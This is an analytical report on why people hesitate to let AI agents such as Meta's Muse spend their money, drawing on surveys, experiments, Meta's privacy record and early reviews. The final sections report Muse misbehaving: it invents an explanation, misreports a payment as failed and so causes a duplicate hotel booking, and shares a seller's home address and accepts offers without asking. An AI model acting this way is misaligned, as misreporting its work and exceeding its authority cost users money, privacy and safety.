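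Muse's terms fit less well with what people expect when the agent makes a mistake. Link holds the user responsible for what her agent buys. In Consumer Reports' survey, only 6% said the consumer should be most responsible if an agent made a harmful financial decision without their specific approval. Forrester's respondents expected the AI platform to be responsible for mistakes with purchases. In Adyen's survey, the most common condition for trusting AI with the final purchase, at 34%, was knowing who was responsible for a wrong item.

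People may accept more of the blame for a purchase they approved. Opinion was also more divided in the YouGov and Visa survey, where 28% of likely users put the user first in line to take responsibility for an unwanted purchase and 36% put the user last. Even so, a parent who approved a $54 total for a size 12 coat will probably not expect to be held responsible if the size is wrong.

### Paid recommendations

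In Quad's survey, 75% said they would trust AI agents less if payments from brands influenced the recommendations, and the same share would trust the brands less for paying. The question was leading, since few people would probably say that such payments increase their trust. The result shows that people dislike the idea, but not whether they would stop using an agent because of it, and shoppers have put up with sponsored search results for years.

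Other surveys suggest that many people already suspect something of the kind. Chain Store Age's *Survey: Some skepticism remains among AI shopping agent users* covers research by the media agency Horizon Media, in which 76% said AI shopping agents should work for them but only 27% believed they did. In the Omnisend survey that TechRadar covered, 42% thought the main aim of AI in shopping was to increase sales.

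Approving each purchase offers little protection against paid recommendations. If a brand has paid to be at the top of the list, the parent will see an accurate price for a good coat, but not the better one that Muse left out. To judge the recommendation, she would have to repeat the search herself. In Visa's survey with Morning Consult, nearly half of the Gen Z and millennial users of AI shopping assistants said they had bought things they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The assistants may have found products that suited these shoppers, or they may have been good at persuading them to buy.

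### Age and experience

Younger people are more willing to let AI buy for them, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the February Ipsos poll, 27% of Gen Z would let an agent choose and buy without approval, compared with 4% of Gen X and younger boomers. In YouGov's December poll, 20% of Gen Z and 12% of boomers trusted AI to place orders.

Gen X, people born between 1965 and 1980, gave the oddest answers. EMARKETER reports that 45% of them told YouGov they were at least somewhat likely to let AI agents buy things for them, almost the same as the 47% for Gen Z. Yet hardly any accepted the full delegation that Ipsos asked about. The obvious explanation is that middle-aged people are happy to let an agent buy things only if they can supervise it. If so, an agent that asks before buying should appeal to a much wider range of ages than the polls on full delegation suggest.

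Older people do accept AI for some shopping tasks. In the December poll, 75% of Gen X and 66% of boomers trusted it to compare prices, compared with 51% of Gen Z.

Experience with AI seems to matter more than age. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they definitely or probably would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. People who trust AI are also more likely to use it every day, so this doesn't prove that using AI makes people trust it.

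Using AI to shop isn't enough to make people comfortable letting it buy things for them. PwC's *AI powered consumer* surveyed 1,000 New Zealanders who had used AI for shopping in the past year. It found that 97% trusted AI's recommendations at least somewhat, but only 31% were comfortable with agents completing purchases. Experience can also give people a reason not to let AI pay. In another Gartner survey, from late 2025, 62% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said that information from it had wasted their time, and 54% said they had to double-check everything it told them.

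### Whether the reluctance is fading

People are using AI for shopping much more than they were. In Adyen's British survey, the share using AI assistants to shop rose from 12% to 28% in a year. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that use of AI shopping tools roughly doubled between mid-2024 and early 2026. But these figures are mostly about research. None of these surveys gives an earlier result for the same question about letting an agent pay, so comparing Omnisend's 66% with its later 20%, or Gartner's January result with Croud's August one, does not show a trend.

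Forrester suggests patience, using Apple Pay as a comparison. Apple Pay was fast, secure and free, yet it took more than a decade for a quarter of American online adults to say they had used it in the past three months. But Apple Pay replaced a card that already worked well, and an agent that finds a coat as well as paying for it saves much more effort.

No published poll appears to have asked about Muse by name. The closest match in these surveys is probably Accenture's middle option, where the agent makes the final choice and the consumer pays, which 32% would accept. Unlike in that option, Muse users can reject the agent's choice, which should make them more comfortable, but Muse also handles the payment, which may make them less comfortable.

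Some people say they have already gone further. Ipsos found that 9% had let AI buy things automatically, and EY's *AI sentiment study* (2026) found that 10% of people worldwide had used AI agents to buy products in the previous six months. A Consumer Reports survey gives a reason to doubt such answers. In that survey, 1% of Americans said they had used a financial service where AI made decisions for them, but when asked what they had used, most described ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection and scheduled transfers. Some of the people in the Ipsos and EY surveys may likewise have been thinking of recurring deliveries.

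## Experiments on handing decisions to machines

Surveys can show how many people would refuse an AI agent, but not easily why, because people who refuse differ in many ways from people who accept. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as whether the user may overrule the machine, and see whether behaviour changes. The best-known experiments of this kind are about forecasting and predate today's AI agents.

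### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula that forecasts better. In their first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants and guessed each one's percentile for performance in the class. A statistical model predicted the same percentiles from the same data.

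Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The researchers found the same pattern in three more studies. In the largest, 1,036 people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

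Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own mistakes didn't reliably lower their confidence in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People also expected far too much of the model. In the large airline study, those with no experience of it thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.

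If this carries over to shopping, a parent may stop using Muse after it once orders a coat in the wrong size, even though she has made the same mistake herself and kept shopping.

Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. This comparison between separate studies is only suggestive, but it would mean that some of the reluctance is about being replaced. Shoppers using Muse would likewise mostly be handing over their own choices.

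### A little control over the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers looked for a way to make people more willing. They asked 288 people to predict how real high school students had scored on a maths test, again as percentiles, for a bonus of up to $5. Everyone learned that a model was available and that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied what people could do with its forecasts:

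| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing: they had to accept every forecast | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were happier with the process and lost less confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

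In an experiment with real money at stake, letting people intervene more than doubled the number who used the model. This is probably the best experimental argument for Muse's approval step. It also suggests that a shopper who can reject a coat will be more forgiving when Muse proposes a bad one.

But approving a purchase differs somewhat from adjusting a forecast. A forecaster who thought the model was slightly wrong could change its answer slightly, while a shopper who thinks a coat is slightly wrong has to accept it or spend time having Muse look again. Forecasts also have right answers, and the forecasters knew roughly how good the model was. A shopper has no similar measure of how close Muse's choice is to the coat she would have liked best.

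### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, finding that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. They note that people already rely heavily on services such as Google Search and Netflix, yet companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to make it look human. One of their examples is Stitch Fix, which picks clothes for its customers.

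The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because someone who takes advice still makes the decision. Participants in the 2015 admissions study also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw any forecasts (3.04 versus 2.70). People may think well of algorithms at first and become less keen when they see mistakes or have to give up the final say. That would fit the polls in which far more people trust AI to compare prices than to place orders.

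Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective than for tasks they see as objective. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain much of the tension between algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Buying a raincoat may seem objective to a shopper who only needs something waterproof in size 8, but subjective to one who needs a coat her daughter will be willing to wear.

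### An assistant that fills the basket

The experiment closest to Muse is in *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), by researchers at the University of Patras and elsewhere. They analysed data from 72 experienced adult online shoppers, who did three tasks in a mock shop with a chat assistant. In some tasks the assistant only recommended a product and the person did the clicking. In others the assistant put the product in the basket, applied any coupon, chose the shipping and went to the final review screen. The person could undo or edit any of these steps, and nobody paid for anything.

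The researchers also varied what the assistant explained. About half the participants got bare messages about what it was doing. The others also got a preview of its next steps and a short reason for them. The table gives the effect of letting the assistant act, compared with having it only recommend:

| Measure | Bare messages | Preview and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.35 points lower | About 0.6 points higher |
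| Sense of control | 0.61 points lower | Roughly unchanged |
| Unease | 0.75 points higher | Higher by a similar amount |
| Time per task | 26 seconds shorter | Shorter by a similar amount |
| Odds of overriding the assistant | 3 times as high | Higher by a similar amount |

People trusted the assistant less and felt less in control when its messages were bare, even though they could undo everything and had no money at risk. Some of the discomfort that pollsters attribute to payment may therefore begin earlier, when the agent starts choosing and clicking, in which case an approval step at the end would not remove it.

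This doesn't necessarily contradict the forecasting result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared having some control with having none, while the Patras team compared doing the shopping oneself with checking an assistant's work. People can prefer an agent that asks first to one that doesn't, and still feel more comfortable doing the job themselves.

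The preview and reasons raised trust more than keeping the assistant from acting did. They also lowered unease by about half a point whether or not the assistant acted, but people were still more uneasy when it acted. They didn't make people override it less, which is good if the overrides were sensible. This suggests that Muse's approval requests should explain why it chose an item as well as give the price, as many Americans told Ipsos they would want.

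The threefold increase in overrides is uncertain (the plausible range is 1.3 to 6.9), and some of it results from the design, because an assistant that only recommends leaves fewer actions to reverse. The paper also reports an average transparency rating of 5.18 on what it calls a five-point scale, which is impossible. Either the scale or the average is wrong, so the point differences in the table may be less reliable than they look. This problem doesn't affect the times and overrides, which come from computer logs.

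Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes two field experiments and several lab studies by the marketing professor Guiyang Xiong and three colleagues. Shoppers who felt that AI was assisting them rather than deciding for them were more likely to buy and less likely to return what they bought. This suggests that sellers can leave shoppers in charge without losing sales.

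Meng, Mahapatra and Xiao (2026), in *Substitutive and augmentative delegation in genAI-assisted shopping*, asked different groups about using generative AI at different stages of shopping. Mixed feelings were stronger among those asked about discovering and comparing products than among those asked about buying them. This fits poorly with the idea that people are comfortable with AI until it spends their money, but is consistent with Sataua's argument that people want to keep searching and choosing for themselves. However, having mixed feelings is different from refusing. Someone could be torn about AI-assisted browsing because she finds it so useful, yet have no mixed feelings about automatic payment because she is simply against it.

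### When shoppers would let an agent buy unasked

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied when people would let a shopping agent buy without asking first. They work for the research arm of ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion company. They wrote 270 shopping scenarios based on real reviews of clothes and hotels, and had 15 people judge them in the role of the shopper. For each scenario, the person chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically.

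The researchers started with scenarios in which the product suited the shopper's taste, the reviews settled her main worry, the price was normal, and she could return it. Even then, only 26 of 63 judgments allowed the agent to buy automatically. Another 33 were for asking first, and 4 were against buying at all.

The researchers then changed one detail at a time, such as removing the information about fit or making the sale final, and people's willingness to allow an automatic purchase shifted sharply. A very low price didn't necessarily reassure them. When the low price was unexplained and the seller was new and unrated, people allowed an automatic purchase in only 15 of 62 judgments.

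Across all the scenarios, about half the judgments favored asking first, which is what Muse does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 31 of 35 people also chose "ask" when given the same choice as a standing rule for spending money in a simulated day. I take these results as fairly good evidence that asking is the right default for a new shopping agent, but weaker evidence that people will still want it to ask after the fiftieth order.

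The 15 judges disagreed a great deal, most of all about price and taste. Much of the disagreement seems to have been personal rather than random. For the typical judge, a simple statistical rule based on their own earlier answers predicted their later ones correctly about 72% of the time. A rule based on everyone else's answers was right between 30% and 68% of the time, depending on the judge. So Muse could perhaps learn, from a few dozen approvals and refusals, which purchases a particular user would be happy not to review.

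This is a small study, and two of its 15 judges were also authors, though one joined the project only after judging. Leaving out both didn't change the main results. The outside judges still withheld permission to buy automatically in 56% of their judgments on the most favourable scenarios.

### Bin bags and dresses

These experiments suggest that people would let a machine buy bin bags more readily than a dress. Bin bags have a capacity and a price per bag, so most people would see choosing them as an objective task. In the ZOZO study, 25% of judgments about clothes allowed an automatic purchase, compared with 50% for hotel rooms. Hotel rooms can be expensive, so a low price can't be the only reason people are willing to delegate.

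Wheeler and colleagues give another reason to expect a difference. They asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Each person rated nine tasks drawn at random from 45, in areas such as travel, health and money. People wanted the agent to do more when they expected it to save them money, and less when they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling. Few people are likely to have that worry about routine purchases such as bin bags.

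Objectivity doesn't explain all of that study's results. People were keenest to delegate communication and travel, and least keen to delegate mental health, physical health and work. Checking symptoms is arguably more objective than writing to a friend, but a mistake could do much more harm. Bin bags are again an easy case when judged by potential harm, because buying the wrong size is only a nuisance.

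This is all inference, because none of these researchers directly compared cheap household goods with clothes. Gartner's poll is a reason for caution, since few of its respondents would leave even household supplies to AI. People may hand over a purchase only when doing so is worth the trouble. Bin bags carry little risk, but they also take little time to buy, and a regular delivery can already supply them without AI. Letting AI buy the dress would save a whole afternoon, which someone who hates shopping would welcome but someone who loves it would miss.

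Users who trust Muse with one kind of purchase may not trust it with another. Shimizu and colleagues tried to predict one judge's answers about hotels from that judge's answers about clothes, and vice versa. The predictions were right less than a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options. Because this result comes from only one judge, it is weak evidence at most.

### How much pretend purchases can tell us

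None of these experiments had an agent spend participants' own money. Dietvorst and colleagues paid people according to their choices, but the task was forecasting. In other experiments, people filled a mock basket, played a shopper or imagined handing over a task, without spending their own money. Xiong's field experiments come closer to ordinary shopping because they link the feeling of being in charge to purchases and returns, but they tested AI recommendations, not agents that pay.

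It's hard to know which way pretend shopping biases the results. People may be too relaxed about an agent that can't cost them anything. In the ZOZO study, 29% of judgments allowed the agent to buy automatically even when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, but participants would never have to wear it. Pretend shopping also hides the benefits of using an agent. Saving 26 seconds on a researcher's task is worth very little, while a parent who needs a raincoat by Friday might put up with some unease. Shimizu and colleagues note that answers to made-up scenarios have matched real behaviour in at least one other field, which is somewhat reassuring.

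I would trust the comparisons within each experiment more than the absolute figures. It is believable that people prefer an agent they can overrule and that explanations help. But I would not read the 26 out of 63 as a forecast that 41% of shoppers will let an agent buy for them.

The experiments are also short, and their results differ on how experience with AI affects people's willingness to use it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, while the forecasters in 2015 avoided the model after seeing it perform. Both findings could be true. People who had bad experiences with AI may have stopped using it, leaving the users it suited. The forecasters also saw every error as soon as it happened, while a shopper who likes her raincoat usually won't find out that a better one was available for $10 less.

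## Whether the distrust is of AI agents or of Meta

Participants in those experiments had little reason to ask which company was behind the machine, whereas people who use Muse know it comes from Meta. A parent who won't let Muse buy a raincoat may object to any AI spending her money, or she may object to Meta in particular and be happy to use the same agent from her bank.

Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life* raises objections both to AI agents in general and to Meta. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says an agent's mistakes are worse than "a bad recommendation or a creepy ad" because they could damage someone's reputation, leak medical information or empty a bank account. Those risks would apply equally to an agent from Google or Amazon. The article's objection to Meta is that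 the company's advertising business depends on collecting personal data and that it has shown disregard for young users' mental health.

One person can distrust both AI agents and Meta. Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, writes that he loves AI but finds it hard to trust in its current state, and "that goes double for Muse". He likes the idea of an AI that works quietly in the background, so he is the sort of customer Meta might have hoped to win. But part of his extra worry is about what Muse can do, and would apply whichever company had built it. He argues that Muse has deeper control over apps and devices than its rivals, and so more chances to make mistakes.

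### The record that critics cite

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a privacy case against Facebook, as Meta was then called, in 2011. The settlement order became final in 2012. It barred the company from misrepresenting how private or secure people's information was, or how much of it third parties received, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*.

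In 2019 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking that order by deceiving users about how far they could control their own information. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and to restructure its approach to privacy from the board down. The FTC's chairman said that despite repeated promises of control, "Facebook undermined consumers' choices". In 2018, Facebook had acknowledged that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*).

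This part of the record matters most for Muse because Meta is again asking people to trust its promise that they are in control.

On 16 December 2025 Meta was due to start using people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to decide which ads and posts to show them. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reports that users could opt out only by giving up the chatbot. Meta called the change a "natural progression". Its privacy and data-policy manager, Christy Harris, said people already assumed this was happening and Meta wanted to tell them before it began. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy".

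Meta announced this change ten weeks ahead, so it did not deceive users this time, but the change shows that the company can alter how it uses people's conversations after they have got used to having them. Critics also complain that Meta assumes consent. In July, Fortune (2026) reported outrage among Instagram users after Meta let people apply AI edits to other people's public photos without asking the owners.

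On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks before the Muse launch, Meta agreed to settle US states' claims that Instagram and Facebook had harmed young users. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that 29 states took part, while The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* reports 48.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) confirms this breakdown. Both lists omit Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The Journal's count of 48 may include Washington, D.C., as a state.

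Under the deal, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and about $5 billion more if certain conditions are met, according to MLex (2026). The Wall Street Journal reports that the full sum depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar concessions. The deal still needed a federal court's approval when the states announced it.

The states alleged that Meta designed features that drove compulsive use, misled families about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. The settlement, reached eight days after the trial began, doesn't establish that the allegations were true. The allegations are more relevant to shoppers who fear losing control of their spending than to those who worry that Muse will order the wrong coat. Someone who believes that Meta built Instagram to keep teenagers scrolling has a reason to wonder whether it will also design products to make adults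 buy more.

None of these cases was about stolen card details or unauthorised purchases. Meta's record gives people good reason to doubt what it says about their data, but much less reason to expect it to misuse their cards. In a Link purchase, Muse never sees the card.

### Meta's promises and how to check them

Meta's reply to its critics is mostly a list of commitments, and an outsider can test some of them much better than others:

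| Promise | What an outsider can check | What only Meta can see |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose what Muse connects to | The settings, and the permissions on their own phone or computer | What Muse does with the data once it is in Meta's cloud |
| Users can disconnect a service | Whether the other service still lists Muse as connected | Whether Meta keeps copies of what Muse already read |
| Users can opt out of training | That the switch exists | Whether Meta leaves their data out |
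| Muse data stays out of the ad systems | Whether related ads start to appear | Where the data goes inside the company |

A dispute in September led to a good example of an outside check. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission, and Meta denied it. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app to see whether it could open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. The Mac blocked it, as it does unless the user has granted the app the Full Disk Access permission. Reece then tried to get in through another app that might have that permission, and the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed.

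Reece is therefore fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission, though he couldn't establish what had happened on Aten's machine. Muse had confused matters by making up an explanation.

Reece could run the test because Apple enforces the rule on a computer he owns. He could not have run it on Muse's virtual machine, which is in Meta's cloud.

Control also means less when a setting is on by default, as the training setting is, according to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026). Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees raised privacy concerns after the launch. One employee wrote that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta called the problems in these posts isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

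People at Meta can also be involved in a task that a user thinks she has given to software. *Meta Muse uses human staff for some functions* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Meta staff take over some of the phone calls Muse makes for users. This doesn't break any of the promises in the table, but it would surprise someone who had read only those promises.

Critics doubt Meta's advertising promise the most. A researcher could test it by opening a few hundred new accounts, using half of them to tell Muse about a plan to take up kayaking, and comparing the Instagram ads that appear on the two sets of accounts. If far more ads for paddles appeared on the kayaking accounts, that would suggest Meta was breaking the promise. If not, that would be mildly reassuring, but Meta could still be using the data in ways too subtle for the test to detect.

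The researcher would have to stop before buying a kayak, because many shops already report their sales to Meta so that it can measure how well its ads work. Once the parent has bought her raincoat, the shop might report the sale to Meta's advertising systems. That would not break Meta's promise, which covers only conversations and the data on the virtual machine.

The promise also doesn't extend to Meta's other products. If she asks Meta AI about raincoats on Instagram, Meta can use the conversation to choose her ads, which it has promised not to do with Muse. Fried points out that not all of Muse's privacy protections apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram. Many users probably won't know the difference.

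Meta has already paid $5 billion for deceiving users, so it would be taking a serious legal risk if it lied about these promises. That is a good reason to think they are true today, but a weaker reason to expect them to last, because a company can usually change its policy if it gives notice, as Meta did with its chatbot.

The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised would help more than any policy, because Meta couldn't read a user's past conversations even if it changed its policy. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that Meta's servers run the software Meta describes, and some people would not believe the result. Reece writes that many people still think, without evidence, that Instagram listens to them through their phone's microphone, and he expects that no amount of technical evidence will settle their concerns about Muse.

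### Whose side the agent is on

A shopper could believe Meta's privacy promises and still doubt that Muse will choose what is best for her. The word "agent" may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, as a lawyer has, but today's AI agents have no such duty, according to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. Meta also has its own interests. Fried reports that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said he expects to profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions".

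If the seller pays that fee, Meta earns nothing when Muse tells the parent that last year's coat is good enough. If the fee is 2%, Meta gets $1.08 from a $54 raincoat and $1.80 from a $90 one, so it has a slight incentive to recommend the more expensive coat. It has a stronger incentive to send her to a shop that pays the fee. If one shop sells the coat for $54 and pays the fee, and another sells it for $50 and doesn't, Meta makes $1.08 by sending her to the first shop, where she pays $4 more.

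Sellers are also Meta's main customers, because they buy its ads. Critics can point to evidence that the company has put that income ahead of its users' interests. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* honours reporting based on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its responses to advertisers it suspected included charging them more. The $16 billion was a projection, not a measured total, but even a much smaller sum would be awkward for a company that now offers to shop for people.

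The best reply is that Meta stands to lose far more than it could gain by choosing badly. If the parent spends $1,000 a year through Muse, a 2% fee brings in $20. Pushing her from the $54 coat to the $90 one earns an extra 72 cents. Meta would lose money on average if the push created even a one in 25 chance that she stopped using Muse for a year. A fee on completed sales may also suit buyers better than advertising, since advertisers often pay for a click whether or not the customer likes what she finds. And people already accept help from businesses that sellers pay. A credit card company takes a cut of nearly every purchase, though it has little reason to care which coat the customer picks.

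This reply is convincing about bad choices that the customer can see. A parent who asked for something under $60 will notice a $90 coat, but she won't notice that another shop had the same coat for $4 less, so Meta wouldn't lose her as a customer over it. The comparison with credit cards also fails for choices she can't see, because the card company doesn't choose the shop.

Outsiders could check for this kind of steering fairly easily by giving Muse the same few hundred shopping tasks from different accounts, recording which shops it picked, and comparing the prices with those elsewhere. This would show whether Muse regularly passed over cheaper offers from shops that pay no fee. They would need to allow for honest reasons to prefer a shop, such as faster delivery or a website that Muse can use easily.

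The conflict of interest would exist at any company that lets sellers pay for its agent, even one with a spotless privacy record. The objection is to the business model, and an agent that earned money only from its users would largely avoid it. Horizon Media also found doubts about whom AI shopping agents work for, and those doubts were about agents in general.

### How much of the reluctance is about Meta

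Most of the reluctance in the surveys can't be about Meta, because the pollsters mostly asked about AI agents without naming a company. A few respondents may have had a specific company in mind, but there is no reason to think it was usually Meta. That is especially true of the Consumer Reports survey, which NORC carried out almost a year before Muse existed.

Distrust of Meta would add to this, but by an unknown amount. None of the surveys covered so far published figures comparing willingness to let Meta's agent pay with willingness to let one from Amazon, Google, Apple, OpenAI or a bank do so. The nearest evidence is the poll by Visa and Morning Consult, in which a bank's backing added about eight points to trust in an AI agent. Meta's name could reduce trust by that much or more, but the poll did not include Meta as an option.

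General opinions of Meta are a poor guide to whether people would let Muse spend their money. Reece writes that most people don't trust the company, and he may well be right. But Roytburg reports that by October 2025 Meta was claiming more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI, although that figure includes activity across all its apps. People often use products from companies they say they distrust. It is harder to guess whether they would do so with their money at stake, because a bad purchase, unlike an embarrassing ad, might cost them $54.

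A pollster could measure the Meta effect fairly easily by describing the same agent to three random groups of 1,000 people and changing only the company's name. One group would read that the agent was Meta's, another that it was Amazon's, and the third that it was their own bank's. In every version, the agent would ask before each purchase and pay with a single-use card. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so an effect as large as the one for banks would be easy to see. A fourth group could read about the same agent with no company named. If they were nearly as reluctant as the people who read about Meta, a better reputation for Meta would do little to reduce reluctance to use Muse.

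## How well Muse and other agents shop

People have good reason not to let an agent spend their money if it shops badly, whichever company built it. The evidence about Muse comes from journalists who tried it for between a day and a week, and from a few failures that users and Meta employees described. Researchers have run much larger experiments on other agents, mostly with models that are now more than a year old.

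### Three errands on Muse's second day

In a test by PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, Muse completed none of three tasks: reordering six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and booking a table through Resy, a restaurant reservation service. PYMNTS published the results in *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* on 9 September, the day after the launch.

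Before Muse could look up the earlier toilet paper order, the tester had to give it an Amazon login through a secure link. Gmail and Calendar each needed separate authorization. Muse used Link to pay, but the checkout still didn't go through. PYMNTS doesn't explain exactly where the pizza order and the reservation stalled, or whether Muse, Link or the websites were at fault. Amazon blocks Muse, which may be why the toilet paper order failed.

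PYMNTS then reordered the toilet paper directly on Amazon in under 30 seconds. It concluded that Muse's struggle "had little to do with the AI's reasoning" and blamed the logins, connections and checkout.

That is plausible, but these errands could hardly have exposed bad reasoning. Reordering the same toilet paper involves no choice. It is also one of the worst tasks to give an agent, because Amazon has already removed nearly all the work. Suppose connecting the accounts takes 15 minutes. Even if Muse saved the full 30 seconds on each order, the user would need 30 orders to make up the setup time. Someone who hands over a half-hour search makes it up on the first day. A failed checkout is a more serious complaint, since it can waste the user's time on every order.

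### What later reviewers found

Three days later, Karissa Bell (2026) wrote in Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that there was "very little learning curve". She and PYMNTS may both be right, because chatting with Muse is easy but connecting it to a dozen accounts is tedious.

In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) gave Muse a job that suits an agent much better, scanning eBay twice a day for good deals on the vintage electronics he collects. The first list was poor, with items in bad condition or not quite what he wanted. He then told Muse to include only Buy It Now listings for items in excellent condition or new in box, newest first. After that, he writes, "it worked perfectly" and saved him about 30 minutes of searching a night. He still didn't know how comfortable he was with AI making purchases for him.

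His week shows why people might sensibly trust Muse to search before they trust it to buy. Muse's first attempt was wrong and its second was right, but the mistake only meant that he glanced at a bad list. If Muse had been buying, he might have had to return a broken Palm organiser.

The Week's *Muse* (2026) also carried a warm verdict in October, calling it a "genuinely impressive" digital helper.

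By late November Meta had addressed some of PYMNTS's complaints by adding Shop Pay and direct connections to some British retailers. For flights, Muse can use Duffel, a British company whose software connects directly to live travel systems. PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, notes that Muse can also book on an airline's own website, but then has to use its browser and ask the user to handle logins and approvals. Direct connections should make failed checkouts rarer, because the agent doesn't have to navigate pages designed for people. No outlet appears to have repeated PYMNTS's three errands, though, so it is hard to tell how much rarer.

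### Failures since launch

The most worrying payment problem arose when Muse booked a two-day hotel stay. The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a reporter's attempt to book a Marriott in Santa Monica. The details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI wrote and no human checked before publication, so they deserve some caution. According to an error message Muse displayed, the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the reporter sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff had to cancel one to prevent a second bill of $408 plus taxes and fees.

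Le Fil IA doesn't mention how many payments the reporter approved, but an approval step could fail in a case like this. If an agent reports that a payment failed and asks to try again, most people will agree, and the second request will look right because it is for the same room at the same price. Link considers refunds for double charges, but it might treat two separate bookings as two purchases.

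Disputes over such bookings could be hard to settle. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether sellers' websites are ready for agents, gives the example of a page that lists a nightly rate with a mandatory charge included but doesn't mention tax. When an agent books the room, only the agent has a record of what the page displayed at that moment. That record is harder to trust if the agent has already misreported whether a payment went through.

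The best-known failure involved selling. In late September Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) reports that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer had brought his wife and daughter and waited 20 minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Robb said he had entered his address as the pickup location but never agreed to let Muse share it, and that Muse accepted lowball offers without asking him.

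Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). While Meta was still investigating, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that the seller, Robb, had a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited.

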